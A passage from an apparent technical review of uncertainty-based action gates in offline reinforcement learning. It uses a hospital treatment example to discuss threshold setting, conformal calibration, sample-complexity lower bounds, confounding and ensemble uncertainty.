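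The exit probability is also unknown, so the hospital has to estimate it from the same records. This is easiest when the comparator is the doctors' usual practice, because the hospital can count the recorded episodes that contain a refused action. It should count only episodes left out of the data matrix, because including a record lowers the norm of the action it records. With λ = 1, treatment C has a norm of 0.71 when its one record is included and 1 when it is not. Even if none of 100 left-out episodes contains a refused action, the exit probability could still be about 3%.

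For any other comparator, the hospital has to reweight the episodes by how much more likely the comparator was than the doctors to choose the same actions. If the comparator gives a treatment five times as often as the doctors on each of ten days, an episode with that treatment every day gets a weight of almost ten million, so a few patients can determine the estimate. If the comparator uses a treatment the doctors never gave, no episode contains it, so the estimate misses those exits.

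### Thresholds from theory

Setting τ = ε/(2Hβ) keeps the prediction part of the bound below a target ε. For a target of 1 and β = 2, this gives τ = 0.025, which requires about 1,600 records in each feature direction. With the far larger β that the theory requires, a real hospital's gate would reject nearly everything, and the exit term would approach H.

In core-set planning, Yin and colleagues use a threshold of 1. Adding a pair to the core set reduces its squared norm from u² to u²/(1 + u²), which is always below 1, so the pair passes after one addition. With a threshold of 0.3, the algorithm might have to add the same pair 11 or 12 times.

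Adding a pair once is enough because the simulator can measure its value as precisely as the proof requires. Quadrupling the number of rollouts halves the noise. For ten features, γ = 0.9 and an error of 1 when the maximum return is 10, the theorem sets the number of rollouts from each core pair at more than ten trillion.

Each record in a fixed dataset is one patient, and nobody can rerun that patient's treatment to reduce the noise. The theorem also sets λ to a tiny value, about 10⁻⁹ in this example. With that λ, a threshold of 1 would allow any treatment with a single record, including treatment C. With λ = 1, the same threshold would allow every treatment, because no feature vector of length 1 or less can have a norm above 1.

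### Counts and percentiles

A threshold is easier to interpret when it is stated as a minimum number of records. For discrete problems, Liu and colleagues suggest setting their density threshold to b = n₀/n, where n is the size of the dataset and n₀ is the number of records the analyst considers enough for a reliable estimate. In the tabular case, the matching elliptical threshold is τ = 1/√(λ + n₀).

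For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality gives a value for n₀. The average of 185 independent records is within 0.1 of the true mean with 95% probability. The hospital's rule of 30 records ensures only an error below 0.25. If the guarantee has to hold for 100 treatments at once, an error of 0.1 requires 415 records per treatment instead of 185.

Over many steps, n₀ must also grow faster than √n for the main error term in Liu and colleagues' bound to shrink. Their CartPole test used b = 0.005, 0.001 and 0.0001, which correspond to 50, 10 and 1 records out of 10,000. Larger values of b worked better when the behaviour policy acted at random less often and so produced less varied data.

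Counts are of little use in continuous problems, so Liu and colleagues suggest setting the threshold at a percentile of the estimated density, as they did in their robot experiment. A percentile fixes the share of data similar to the existing dataset that the gate refuses, however accurate the estimates are. If a hospital collected 100 times as many similar records, every elliptical norm would fall to about a tenth of its value, but a percentile rule would still refuse the same share of records.

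A gate that refuses few decisions can still interrupt many episodes. If it refuses 2% of the doctors' decisions, independently from day to day, about 18% of ten-day episodes contain a refusal. Keeping that share at 3% would require refusing only 0.3% of decisions.

### The effect of λ and of feature scaling

The ridge constant λ acts like λ extra records in every direction, including directions with no data. At τ = 0.3, a treatment in a plain table needs 12 records to pass if λ is 0.01, 11 if λ is 1, and only 2 if λ is 10. If λ is 12, even a treatment with no records passes. Anyone who changes λ therefore has to reconsider τ, because the gate refuses nothing unless τ is below 1/√λ.

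The scale of the features matters for the same reason. Suppose 100 patients have the features (0.7, 0), where the second coordinate is the dose of a drug that none of them received. With λ = 1, the data matrix is diag(50, 1). A proposed treatment with features (0.7, 0.7) has a norm of 0.71, so a gate with a threshold of 0.3 rejects it. If someone records the dose in a unit ten times as large, the same treatment has features (0.7, 0.07) and a norm of 0.12, so the gate accepts it.

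The weight on the dose must now be ten times as large, which raises β, so the regression bound accounts for this change but a fixed τ does not. The hospital should scale the dose by a medically meaningful range, such as the largest dose the agent may propose. The common remedy of dividing each feature by its spread in the data fails here because the recorded doses are all the same.

### Calibration on held-out cases

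A threshold can also come from cases in which the agent is known to do badly. Zhang (2026), in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*, does this for an agent that controls generators, batteries and transformers in a simulated power network. The uncertainty score measures how much several neural networks disagree about the distribution of future returns. When the score is too high, a conventional optimisation program takes over. Zhang sets the threshold as follows:

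1. Take states that the agent did not train on. In the simulator, compare the agent's long-run reward and constraint violations from each state with those of a reference policy.
2. Keep the critical states, where the agent does worse than the reference by more than a set tolerance.
3. Compute the uncertainty score of the agent's action in each critical state.
4. Choose the share of critical states that the gate may miss, and set the threshold at that quantile of the scores, counting from the lowest.

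With 100 critical states and a permitted miss rate of 10%, the threshold is roughly the tenth-lowest score, and the fallback takes over in about 90 of those states. Zhang calibrates each trained model separately because the models' raw scores have different scales.

At a miss rate of 10%, the fallback took over in 75.8% of the test episodes. It removed 94.0% of the agent's excess constraint cost in critical states and 90.7% of its shortfall in reward. At a miss rate of 20%, it took over in 61.5% of episodes and removed 88.0% of the excess cost. The rule limits missed problems but not false alarms, so an operator who sets a low miss rate may get an agent that rarely completes an episode without the fallback.

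A percentile threshold on a score based on distance or density in feature space can flag unfamiliar cases reliably and still miss the most harmful ones. In Zhang's comparison, four such scores separated familiar from unfamiliar episodes about as well as the networks' disagreement did. But disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.61 with the loss of reward, while the four scores had slightly negative correlations, between −0.16 and −0.22. One of the four was the Mahalanobis distance, which is closely related to the elliptical norm.

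A hospital can't copy the first step of this procedure. It has no simulator that shows what would have happened to the same patient under two policies, and it may have no reference policy that it knows to be better.

### Conformal calibration

Conformal prediction uses only records to set a limit on a model's error, without assuming that the true values are linear or that the model is accurate. *Conformal Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes* (2023) describes the usual version, which sets aside n records before training and scores each one by the gap between the predicted and actual outcome. It then sorts the scores from smallest to largest and uses the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the limit.

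With 99 records and α = 10%, the limit is the 90th smallest score. A new patient's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so the probability that it falls within the limit is at least 90%. This limit applies to one patient's outcome, including its random variation, whereas βτ limits the error in an expected value.

The argument requires exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the 100 patients is equally likely. A new policy breaks this condition by taking different actions and leading patients into different states. Suppose 95% of the recorded cases are routine, with errors below 0.1, and the rest are complicated, with errors around 0.5. The limit is then below 0.1. If the new policy makes 40% of cases complicated, the limit holds for at most about 60% of cases instead of 90%. *Conformal Prediction Beyond the Horizon* (2025) adds that successive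 steps of one episode depend on each other even when the policy stays the same.

Reweighting can correct for the change of policy if the hospital knows how much more common each kind of case will become. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction in Contextual Bandits* (2022) describes this method, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019. It weights each recorded score by how many times as common that kind of case will become, and adds an infinite score with the weight of the new case. With 99 records that have an average weight of 1 and α = 10%, any case that becomes more than 11 times as common gets an infinite limit, which is not a usable prediction and amounts to a refusal. The weights multiply over several days, so the limit can quickly become infinite.

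*UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses conformal calibration during offline training. It divides the disagreement among value networks by a quantile of the prediction errors on held-out transitions, and treats a state as poorly covered if the result exceeds 1. Upadhyay describes the quantile as a scale factor that makes different tasks comparable and does not claim a guarantee for each state. The method still needs a penalty coefficient for each task. On one walking task, it scored 77.4 with a coefficient of 1 and 82.5 with a coefficient of 0. On a hopping task, the scores were 13.7 and 58.1. These figures come from a single random seed.

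### Calibrating the policy by its risk

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) calibrates how far a new policy may depart from a known safe one. The user sets a limit α on the expected loss, such as the share of patients harmed. If the new policy would choose an action with probability π(a) and the safe policy with probability π₀(a), the method uses the smaller of π(a) and c·π₀(a), where the cap c takes the place of τ, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

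Suppose doctors give treatment A to 90% of patients and D to 10%, and the new policy would give A to 20% and D to 80%. With a cap of c = 1, a third of patients get D. With c = 2, half do, and with c = 8, the new policy applies in full. If A harms 2% of the patients who get it and D harms 10%, a hospital that accepts harm to 5% of patients should set the cap no higher than about 1.2. If doctors never give a treatment, the formula gives it a probability of zero whatever the cap.

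The hospital doesn't know the true rates of harm, so the method estimates them by reweighting the safe policy's records and adding one imaginary case with the worst possible loss. Picking the boldest policy that looks safe would favour caps whose risk the data happen to understate, much as picking the highest average favoured treatment C. Prinster and colleagues therefore start from the safest cap and stop before the first one that fails. If the estimated harm for four increasingly bold caps is 3%, 4%, 6% and 4.5%, a hospital with a limit of 5% uses the second cap, even though the fourth cap's estimate is also below the limit.

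The expected loss is provably at most α plus a term that depends on how much the chosen cap would change if one record were different. The guarantee requires the kinds of cases to stay the same, but they change after the first day of a treatment that affects the patient's later condition. A hospital could avoid this problem by counting a whole ten-day course as one action, but the probability ratios would then multiply over the ten days.

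The guarantee is also an average over possible datasets. A method that leads to 1% harm with half of all datasets and 9% with the other half satisfies a limit of 5%, even though a hospital with one of the worse datasets would exceed it. Guo, Prinster and colleagues (2026) address this in *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* by adding a safety margin to each estimated risk. The margin covers the largest underestimate across all the candidates, because the chosen candidate may be the one whose risk is most underestimated. With enough data, this keeps the chance of exceeding the limit below a level the user sets, but the proof does not cover small datasets.

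### Tuning without trying the policy

Liu and colleagues suggest computing, after training, the share of states in the dataset where the new policy's action passes the gate. If that share is too small, they suggest lowering b and training again.

This check can reveal a gate that is too strict but not one that is too loose. The Q-iteration agent picks an allowed action whenever one has a positive value, so the share mostly measures how many recorded states have at least one allowed action. A gate that allows everything, including treatment C, gets a perfect score. The check also covers only the states the doctors reached, and the new policy may reach others.

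Benchmark studies usually tune by training an agent with each of several settings, running each agent in the simulator and keeping the best. *When is Offline Policy Selection Sample Efficient for Reinforcement Learning?* (2023) notes that most offline papers report results for the best setting without addressing how a user would find it. Testing each setting this way in a hospital would mean treating patients with untested policies.

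Reported scores can also overstate how well a method performs. If ten thresholds are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of 5 points, the highest of the ten scores will be about 8 points too high on average. *Post-Hoc Critic Comparison and Adaptive Routing via Split-Point Analysis* (2026) uses one setting for a whole family of tasks instead of tuning for each dataset. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) recommends treating hyperparameters, the settings a user fixes before training, as part of the method under evaluation.

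Choosing a gate's threshold from the agent's own value estimates is risky. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026), a study of bus scheduling, ranks policies by their average estimated value at the end of training. The hospital's agent values treatment C at 1.0 without a gate and treatment A at 0.5 with one, so by that ranking having no gate would be better. *RAMBO-RL* (2022) instead prefers settings with low, stable value estimates. If a gate assigns zero to refused actions, that rule would favour refusing everything. In the paper's tests, the rule gave worse results than tuning in the real environment.

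Off-policy evaluation is more promising because it estimates each finished policy's return from the records, separately from training. *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) compares four such estimators for healthcare problems and favours fitted Q evaluation, which learns a new Q-function for each policy. In *Hyperparameter Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Paine, Paduraru and colleagues found that offline rankings could identify policies close to the best candidate, but only with a careful choice of training algorithm and value estimator.

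These estimators have settings that must also be chosen, a problem Zhang and Jiang (2021) call a chicken-and-egg situation in *Towards Hyperparameter-free Policy Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their alternative compares candidate value functions with each other and has no settings to tune. It worked on Atari games, but poor value functions made it less reliable in problems with continuous actions, where Zhang and Jiang had to combine it with off-policy evaluation. *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes another offline tuning method, TOReL, which matched or beat selection by four standard estimators on five benchmark datasets.

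No selection method can supply evidence that the records lack. If two thresholds differ only in whether they allow treatment C, the choice between them still rests on data from one patient. To get more evidence, *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small amount of real interaction to choose among policies and improve them. For a hospital, that would mean a supervised trial. If outcomes range from 0 to 1 and vary widely, a trial with 100 patients for each of two thresholds could reliably detect only a difference of about 0.2 or more in the average outcome.

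## When does an action that passes the test still go wrong?

An action can have a tiny elliptical norm and a badly wrong value estimate, in which case no threshold on the norm helps. *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* (Wang, Foster and Kakade, 2020) gives the clearest example. Every policy's Q-function is exactly linear in the features and the data cover all feature directions as evenly as possible, but the example proves that about (d/2)^H records are still needed in the worst case, for d features and H steps.

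### An error that doubles every day

Their construction with eight features and ten days can be described in hospital terms. Each day a patient is in one of five conditions, and the records contain only the first four. Treatment 1 moves the patient to the fifth condition the next day, and treatment 2 leaves the condition unchanged. Patients in the fifth condition stay there whatever the treatment. Each of the eight pairings of a recorded condition with a treatment has its own feature coordinate. The fifth condition has the features (½, ½, ½, ½, 0, 0, 0, 0), where the first four coordinates belong to treatment 1.

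Patients in the recorded conditions receive no reward until day 10, when each receives 1 or −1. In one version of the problem, these two rewards are equally likely and the fifth condition never gives a reward. In the other, the day-10 reward averages 1/1,024, and the rewards in the fifth condition add up to 1 over the ten days. A patient who starts in the fifth condition therefore has an expected return of 0 in the first version and 1 in the second, but the records differ only in whether the day-10 reward averages 0 or 1/1,024. Detecting that difference takes on the order of a million records.

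Suppose the hospital has 80,000 records for each day, or 10,000 per coordinate. With λ = 1, every feature vector of length 1, including the fifth condition's, has an elliptical norm of 0.01, so a gate at τ = 0.05 rejects nothing.

On day 10, the regression gives an estimate v of the fifth condition's value with a standard error of 0.01, as the norm suggests. Everyone who received treatment 1 on day 9 moved to the fifth condition, so all four coordinates for treatment 1 get the weight v. The prediction for the fifth condition is then ½(v + v + v + v) = 2v, which doubles the error. The error doubles again on each earlier day, so by day 1 the standard error is 512 × 0.01, or about 5, for a value that is either 0 or 1. The estimate would be right on average over many datasets, but the hospital has only one. Clipping the estimate to the possible range wouldn't show which of the two values is correct.

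Doubling v is correct if v is correct. On day 9, the fifth condition earns a reward equal to its true day-10 value v*, so it is worth 2v*. But when the estimate is v, the exact backup is v* + v for the fifth condition and v for the recorded conditions under treatment 1. A linear function that equals v on those four coordinates must equal 2v at the fifth condition, so it can't fit the backup unless v = v*. The gate's bound relied on exact backups being linear even when the next day's estimate is wrong, which a linear MDP guarantees but linear Q-functions alone do not.

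The problem is difficult even though it has only 50 states. A gate that counts records would reject the fifth condition, and this is a good fix wherever states repeat often enough to count. To turn the example into a decision, Wang and colleagues add an initial choice between a certain reward of 0.5 and entering the problem. An agent with too few records can't tell which option is better, and the wrong choice loses it 0.5.

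### Rollouts, small shifts and completeness

Core-set planning avoids this growth because Yin and colleagues' algorithm measures whole returns in a simulator. In the example, one simulated episode that begins with treatment 1 in a recorded condition earns 0.5 in one version and nothing in the other, which shows which version is true. A hospital that has only a fixed dataset can't run that episode.

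Without a simulator, one repair is to evaluate only policies close to the doctors' own. Wang and colleagues' bound on the squared error of repeated regression contains the product C₁C₂···C_H, with one factor per day. Each factor compares the features that occur under the policy on that day with the features in the data, in the direction where the data cover the policy's features least well. If every factor is 1.1, the product over ten days is 2.6. In the example, the factors are about 4 and the product is about a million.

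Another fix is to assume Bellman completeness, which means that the Bellman backup of every candidate function is also a candidate. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) calls this assumption much stronger than realizability, which requires only that the candidates include the true Q-function. The paper also notes that earlier work had relaxed either completeness or all-policy coverage, but not both at once.

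Adding features can break completeness. Suppose a hospital adds today's blood pressure to the agent's features. Realizability can't get worse, because the agent can give the new feature a weight of zero. But completeness now also requires tomorrow's expected blood pressure to be a linear function of today's features, and that may be false. This problem is easy to miss because a richer model usually fits better in ordinary regression.

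There is no simple way to check this from the records either. The obvious measure is the average squared gap between a state's estimated value and the reward plus the next state's estimated value. Jiang and Xie explain that this measure also counts the randomness of the next state. Suppose half of all patients improve tomorrow and then earn 1, while the others earn 0. The correct values are 0.5 today and 1 or 0 tomorrow, which give an average squared gap of 0.25 today and 0 tomorrow. A wrong function with values of 0.5 today and 0.75 or 0.25 tomorrow has a gap of 0.0625 on each day, or 0.125 in total, so it scores better than the correct one. Two independent next states from the same starting state would fix the measure, but the records contain only one for each patient. Other corrections need a second set of functions that can represent the backups, which is again a form of completeness.

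### Following the features through time

The ordinary norm missed the doubling because it examines one day at a time. Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation*, propose a measure that would have caught it. They evaluate one policy whose Q-function is linear, without assuming completeness, as follows:

1. Start with the policy's average features at the first step.
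2. Find the matrix B that best predicts the next step's features from the current ones in the data.
3. Apply B again and again, and average the resulting vectors, giving later ones less weight.
4. Compute the squared elliptical norm of that average.

In the ten-day example, B doubles the length of the fifth condition's feature vector every day, even though the true features never change. After nine days, the predicted vector has length 512 and a norm of about 5, which matches the standard error of the estimate.

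If completeness holds, B predicts the expected next features exactly, and the measure reduces to the usual coverage of the policy's average features. Without completeness, the predicted vectors can grow without limit. One version of the error bound uses a coverage measure computed entirely from the dataset, so a hospital could use it to reject an evaluation before relying on the result. However, the measure applies to a whole policy, and the bound still assumes that the policy's Q-function is linear.

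### Covered states that no policy reaches

The fifth condition never appears in the records, so the data in that example cover the features but not the states. Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021) prove in *Offline Reinforcement Learning* that covering the states and actions of every policy isn't enough either. In their problems, no policy has a concentrability coefficient above 16, and one of the only two candidate Q-functions is exactly right for every policy. The number of records any algorithm needs still grows at least as fast as S^(1/3), where S is the number of states.

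Suppose a doctor chooses between an operation and a drug after which 3/8 of patients recover. The operation leads to one of a great many conditions, each with either a 1/4 or a 1/2 chance of recovery. The records cover all conditions equally, including some that the operation never leads to. Patients in those conditions never recover fully, but some reach a third outcome whose reward the records don't show.

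| | Operation worse than the drug | Operation better than the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Share of conditions that the operation can lead to | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance of recovery from those conditions | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance of the third outcome from the other conditions | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Recoveries across all conditions | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Third outcomes across all conditions | 3/8 | 3/8 |

The totals are the same in both columns, so the hospital needs several records of the same condition to tell the columns apart, and these are rare when there are many conditions. Foster and colleagues call the cause over-coverage, because the data include states that no policy can reach. If the two candidate functions serve as the features, a moderately large dataset covers both directions well, so an elliptical gate allows every action.

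The bound grows slowly. For a billion states, it is only about 1,000 records times a constant. But when states are made of continuous measurements, S has no limit, so no fixed number of records is enough for all such problems. The barrier remains even when the records come from a real policy, which can't visit unreachable states. A second theorem shows that the number of records must then grow either with the number of states or exponentially with the coverage coefficient or the effective horizon.

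### Why whole patient histories help

Both theorems assume that the records are separate transitions. One record shows that an operation led to a certain condition, and another shows what happened to some patient in some condition, but nothing links the two records. A full trajectory links the operation, the condition and the outcome, so about 100 complete histories of operated patients would usually be enough to tell a recovery rate of 1/4 from 1/2.

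*Trajectory Data Suffices for Statistically Efficient Learning in Offline RL* (Tkachuk, Weisz and Szepesvári, 2024) proves that this works in general when every policy's Q-function is linear and the data cover every policy. The learner skips states where the choice of action barely matters and adds up the recorded rewards until the next state where it does matter. Without the skipped states, the problem would be a linear MDP. Computing the sum of rewards requires trajectories rather than separate transitions.

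The learner needs on the order of C⁴H⁷d⁴/ε² trajectories, ignoring logarithms, where C is the coverage coefficient and ε the permitted loss. With C = 2, H = 10 days, d = 10 features and ε = 1, that is 1.6 trillion trajectories. No one has found an efficient way to do the computation, because the learner has to search over possible rules for which states to skip.

Tkachuk and colleagues also compare their result with earlier ones. In the table below, "yes" means that the number of records needed doesn't grow with the number of states and doesn't grow exponentially with any other quantity.

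| Records | What the data cover | What the features can represent | Enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transitions | every feature direction | linear MDP | yes |
| Transitions | every feature direction | every policy's Q-function | no |
| Transitions | every policy's states and actions | all backups (completeness) | yes |
| Transitions | every policy's states and actions | every policy's Q-function | no |
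| Transitions | every next state, in proportion to its chance of following any action | every policy's Q-function | yes |
| Trajectories | every policy's states and actions | every policy's Q-function | yes |
| Trajectories | every policy's states and actions | only the evaluated policy's Q-function | no |

A hospital should therefore keep its records linked by patient. This costs little and permits methods that separate transitions don't.

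### When the data cover only one good policy

Hospitals rarely have data that cover every policy. Liu, Snyder and Wei (2026) prove in *On the Complexity of Offline Reinforcement Learning with Q\*-Approximation and Partial Coverage* that covering only the best policy is not enough, even when the candidates include that policy's Q-function and completeness holds.

In one example, doctors give treatment U to half of the patients on arrival and treatment V to the other half. One treatment yields an average reward of 0.5 and the other a slightly higher 0.5 + Δ. The better treatment leads, through one of many intermediate conditions, to a situation where standard care yields a reward of 1. The other leads to a situation where standard care yields 0, while one of two untried treatments yields 1 and the other yields −2.

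A perfectly informed doctor could earn 1 after either choice, so the optimal Q-values of U and V differ only by Δ. But a cautious agent won't use the untried treatments, so it loses 1 + Δ if its first choice is wrong. If Δ is 0.001, it takes about a million records to tell from the first day's rewards which treatment is better. The agent could instead look for two records that share an intermediate condition, which takes about √S records. A random guess loses about half of the largest reward, whereas in most offline problems an agent that can't tell two actions apart loses only the small difference between them.

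U and V each make up half of the first-day records, so they pass any reasonable coverage test. Putting a gate inside the backup to bar the untried treatments doesn't solve the problem. Some intermediate conditions should then have a value of 0 and others 1, but every candidate function gives all of them 1, so completeness for the ordinary backup doesn't carry over to the gated one. Full trajectories don't solve the problem in general either, because a longer version of the example remains hard even with them.

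Liu, Snyder and Wei identify several extra conditions that make the decision tractable. One is a clear gap between the best and second-best action in every state. Another is a changed goal that penalizes the agent for departing from a reference policy. For continuous actions, the decision is tractable if the value falls quickly enough as the action moves away from the best one.

They also change how the agent decides. Suppose the records are consistent with two possibilities: either treatment X earns 1 and Y earns 0, or the reverse. Treatment Z earns 0.99 in both cases. A common form of pessimism finds the candidate Q-function with the lowest value at the start and then follows it, so it picks X or Y and may earn 0. Their rule looks for a policy that loses little under every plausible candidate, so it picks Z, which earns only 0.01 less than the best treatment in either case.

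### When the linear model is slightly wrong

So far we have assumed that the chosen function class contains the true Q-functions. Suppose instead that each true value is only within ε of a linear function. The prediction for a feature vector φ is a weighted sum of the recorded targets, and the misfit in those targets can shift the prediction by at most ε·√n·u(φ), where n is the number of records. If the records are spread evenly over d directions, u(φ) is about √(d/n), so the shift can reach ε√d no matter how large n is.

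For example, suppose the values in the four recorded conditions are all 0.01 above the linear function. The prediction for a patient with features (½, ½, ½, ½) is then too high by 0.02, or 0.01 × √4. With 100 conditions combined in the same way, the error is 0.1. A stricter threshold can't remove this error, because in such balanced data the gate's norm is the same for every feature vector of length 1, so the gate allows all of them or none.

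Simulation doesn't remove the factor √d either. If the Q-functions are linear only up to ε, the loss of the main core-set algorithm of Yin and colleagues is at most

(74·ε·√d / (1−γ)²) · (1 + log(1 + b²/(ε²d)))

where b is a bound on the length of the weight vectors. Take ten features, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, so that the largest return is 10. The first factor is already 23. With b = 10, the logarithmic factor multiplies that by another 17. A second algorithm changes its policy more gradually and has (1−γ) in place of (1−γ)² and 42 in place of 74. Its first factor is 1.3, but it needs more simulation. These are worst cases, and they show how little misfit the theory tolerates.

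The trajectory result of Tkachuk and colleagues is even stricter. In the ten-day example that needed 1.6 trillion trajectories, the misfit must be at most about 0.000000025, ignoring constants and logarithms.

Better features can reduce ε, but they increase d and may break completeness. The hospital can also compare predicted and actual averages for large groups of held-out patients. A clear difference shows that the model is wrong for that group, but agreement doesn't establish that it is right for combinations of features that no patient had.

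### Two patients with the same features

The simplest misfit occurs when the feature map gives different patients the same vector. Suppose two patients differ only in an allergy that the features omit, and a drug has a value of 1 for one patient and 0 for the other. With 99 records in the direction of their shared vector and λ = 1, the norm is 0.1, and with β = 2 the regression bound on the error is 0.2. But the agent makes the same prediction for both patients, so its error is at least 0.5 for one of them.

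More records can make the bound more misleading. With 9,999 of them, the norm is 0.01 and the bound falls to 0.02, but the error for one of the patients is still at least 0.5. Training a group of models on the same features doesn't help, because they can all predict the same average.

The fix is to add a feature that distinguishes the two patients. If the allergy is in the patient's chart, the hospital can add it as a feature, and the gate will then count the records of allergic patients separately. If nobody recorded it, the hospital has to start asking patients about allergies. Widely varying outcomes among similar patients may mean that a feature is missing, but chance can produce the same pattern. Neural networks, which learn their own features, can also fail to distinguish patients who should be kept separate.

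### Hidden reasons for a treatment

An omitted feature does more damage if it also influenced the doctors' choices. Statisticians call it an unmeasured confounder. Suppose doctors can see how ill each patient is but don't record it, and they give a new drug mostly to the milder cases:

| | 500 mild patients | 500 severe patients |
|---|---|---|
| New drug | 450 patients, 80% recover | 50 patients, 40% recover |
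| Standard drug | 50 patients, 90% recover | 450 patients, 50% recover |

The new drug's recovery rate is 10 percentage points lower in both groups. But in the records, 76% of patients on the new drug recovered, against 54% on the standard one. Each drug has 500 records and a norm of about 0.045, so both pass the test, and the agent gives everyone the new drug. The recovery rate is then 60%, compared with 70% if everyone had received the standard drug. If the doctors had ignored severity when choosing, the recorded averages would have been 60% for the new drug and 70% for the standard one, and the agent would have ranked them correctly.

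No test on the features can detect this, because Λ doesn't depend on the recorded outcomes. A lower estimate based on the number of records also fails, because the estimates are precise but wrong.

An action that passes a coverage test can still go wrong if an unrecorded factor influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (Liao, Ren and Yang, 2026) treats this confounding as a separate problem from coverage. In its medical example, the records omit patients' moves to comfort care, so an agent trained on them may recommend withdrawing treatment from patients who should be treated. In driving data, unrecorded bad weather may explain both the braking and the accidents.

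A randomised trial would solve the problem. Without one, the hospital needs another source of information about the hidden factor, such as an instrument, which is something that changes the treatment but has no other connection with the outcome. Suppose the new drug was out of stock on random days, and everyone got the standard drug on those days. 70% of patients recovered on those days, compared with 65% of all patients on normal days. The shortage changed the drug for half of the patients, so the new drug lowers their chance of recovery by 5/0.5 = 10 percentage points, which is the true effect.

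Other sources are proxies, such as a laboratory value that reflects severity, and negative controls, such as an outcome that the drug couldn't have affected. If patients on the two drugs differ in that outcome, something other than the drugs is responsible. Liao and colleagues combine these with several datasets and choose the policy whose lowest plausible value is highest. Each method rests on an assumption that the records can't fully confirm. For instance, the drug-stock example fails if shortages tend to occur during epidemics.

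### When the environment has changed

The records may also be out of date. Suppose an antibiotic cured 80% of 920 recorded patients but now cures 30% because bacteria have become resistant. Λ is unchanged and the norm is still 0.03, so the gate allows the drug. A gate can react when new patients have unfamiliar features, but not when patients with familiar features start responding differently. A selective imitator that stops only when its policies disagree about a state can't react to that change either.

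The hospital can still use the old records if it knows what has stayed the same. Suppose the drug still cures 90% of ordinary infections and 10% of resistant ones, but the share of resistant infections has risen from 1/8 to 3/4. If the old records include the type of infection, the hospital needs only the new share of resistant infections, and no new treatment outcomes, to calculate the new cure rate as ¼ × 90% + ¾ × 10% = 30%. Liao and colleagues use causal diagrams to work out when this kind of transfer is valid. The diagram has to mark which mechanisms may differ between hospitals, and that knowledge must come from outside the data.

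Otherwise the hospital has to track its patients' outcomes. If the cure rate has fallen to 30%, about 6 of the next 20 patients will recover instead of the expected 16. At the old rate, the chance of 6 or fewer recoveries would be about two in a million. The comparison would reveal the change quickly, but only after about 14 patients had received a drug that didn't work.

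## How well does gating work with neural networks?

The guarantees for the elliptical gate assume that the features were fixed before anyone looked at the data. A neural network learns its features from the same data it uses to estimate values, and keeps changing them throughout training, so the proofs about Λ don't apply directly. Researchers instead use other scores that should be high when a prediction may be badly wrong. The gate's performance then depends on how closely the score follows the real error.

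### What replaces Λ

The closest substitute is to finish training, treat the outputs of the network's last hidden layer as φ, and compute the elliptical norm as before. The algebra still holds. For example, at most d/τ² of the records can fail the test, but at τ = 0.3, increasing d from ten to 4,000 raises that limit from 111 records to about 44,000. The error bound βτ no longer holds, because the true values need not be linear in the learned features. The network may also learn to ignore the dose of a drug that no recorded patient received, so an untried dose gets the same small norm as a familiar treatment.

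A more common substitute, which MOReL also uses, is the disagreement within an ensemble of separately trained networks. *Deep autoregressive density nets vs neural ensembles for model-based offline reinforcement learning* (2024) describes a version in which each network trains on its own random resample of the records and also predicts how much outcomes vary by chance. The disagreement between networks should then reflect only the uncertainty that more data could remove.

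In the linear case, β·u(s,a) covers every plausible weight vector, including the true one with high probability. An ensemble contains only a few plausible networks, and the true function may lie outside their range. No known multiplier turns their disagreement into an error bound. Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, describe this as a breakdown between theory and practice. The theory calls for a penalty based on the distance between the learned model and the real environment, but practical methods use various uncertainty estimates instead.

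*Why So Pessimistic?* (2022) reports that more efficient substitutes for full ensembles, which had worked well in supervised learning, did much worse than full ensembles on difficult offline tasks. Even in full ensembles, the members can stop disagreeing during training. Chenreddy and Delage (2026), in *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that fitting a distribution of values to a single target can collapse it to one value, unless something such as early stopping prevents this.

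Chenreddy and Delage also criticise the common practice of taking the lowest value in the ensemble for each action separately. Suppose one network values treatments X and Y at 1 and 0, and another values them at 0 and 1. A policy that gives each treatment to half of the patients is worth 0.5 according to either network, but taking the lowest value for each treatment gives 0. They instead look for the worst case within an ellipsoid of plausible value vectors, which can account for how the actions' values vary together.

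Liu and colleagues' theorem includes a term for error in the estimated density, but a density model's error is hard to measure for images or other complex inputs. Even a correct density would not show whether the network predicts common inputs accurately.

An evidential network estimates its own uncertainty in a single pass. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) uses one to predict the risk that a robot's action will lead to a safety violation. One of the network's outputs acts like a record count. If it quadruples while the other outputs stay the same, the standard deviation of the estimated risk halves. In a table, this count comes from the data, but here the network predicts it, so both the count and the risk estimate can be wrong for an unfamiliar input.

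### How closely the scores track real errors

The evidence for ensembles is mixed. Upadhyay cites 2019 experiments by Ovadia and colleagues in which disagreement among ensemble members was low on familiar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones. Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, trained an ensemble to predict the movements of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Over 200 imagined episodes, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.80 with accumulated prediction error (1 would mean identical rankings, and 0 unrelated ones). The episodes ran without an uncertainty cutoff, so they included very large errors as well as small ones, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve.

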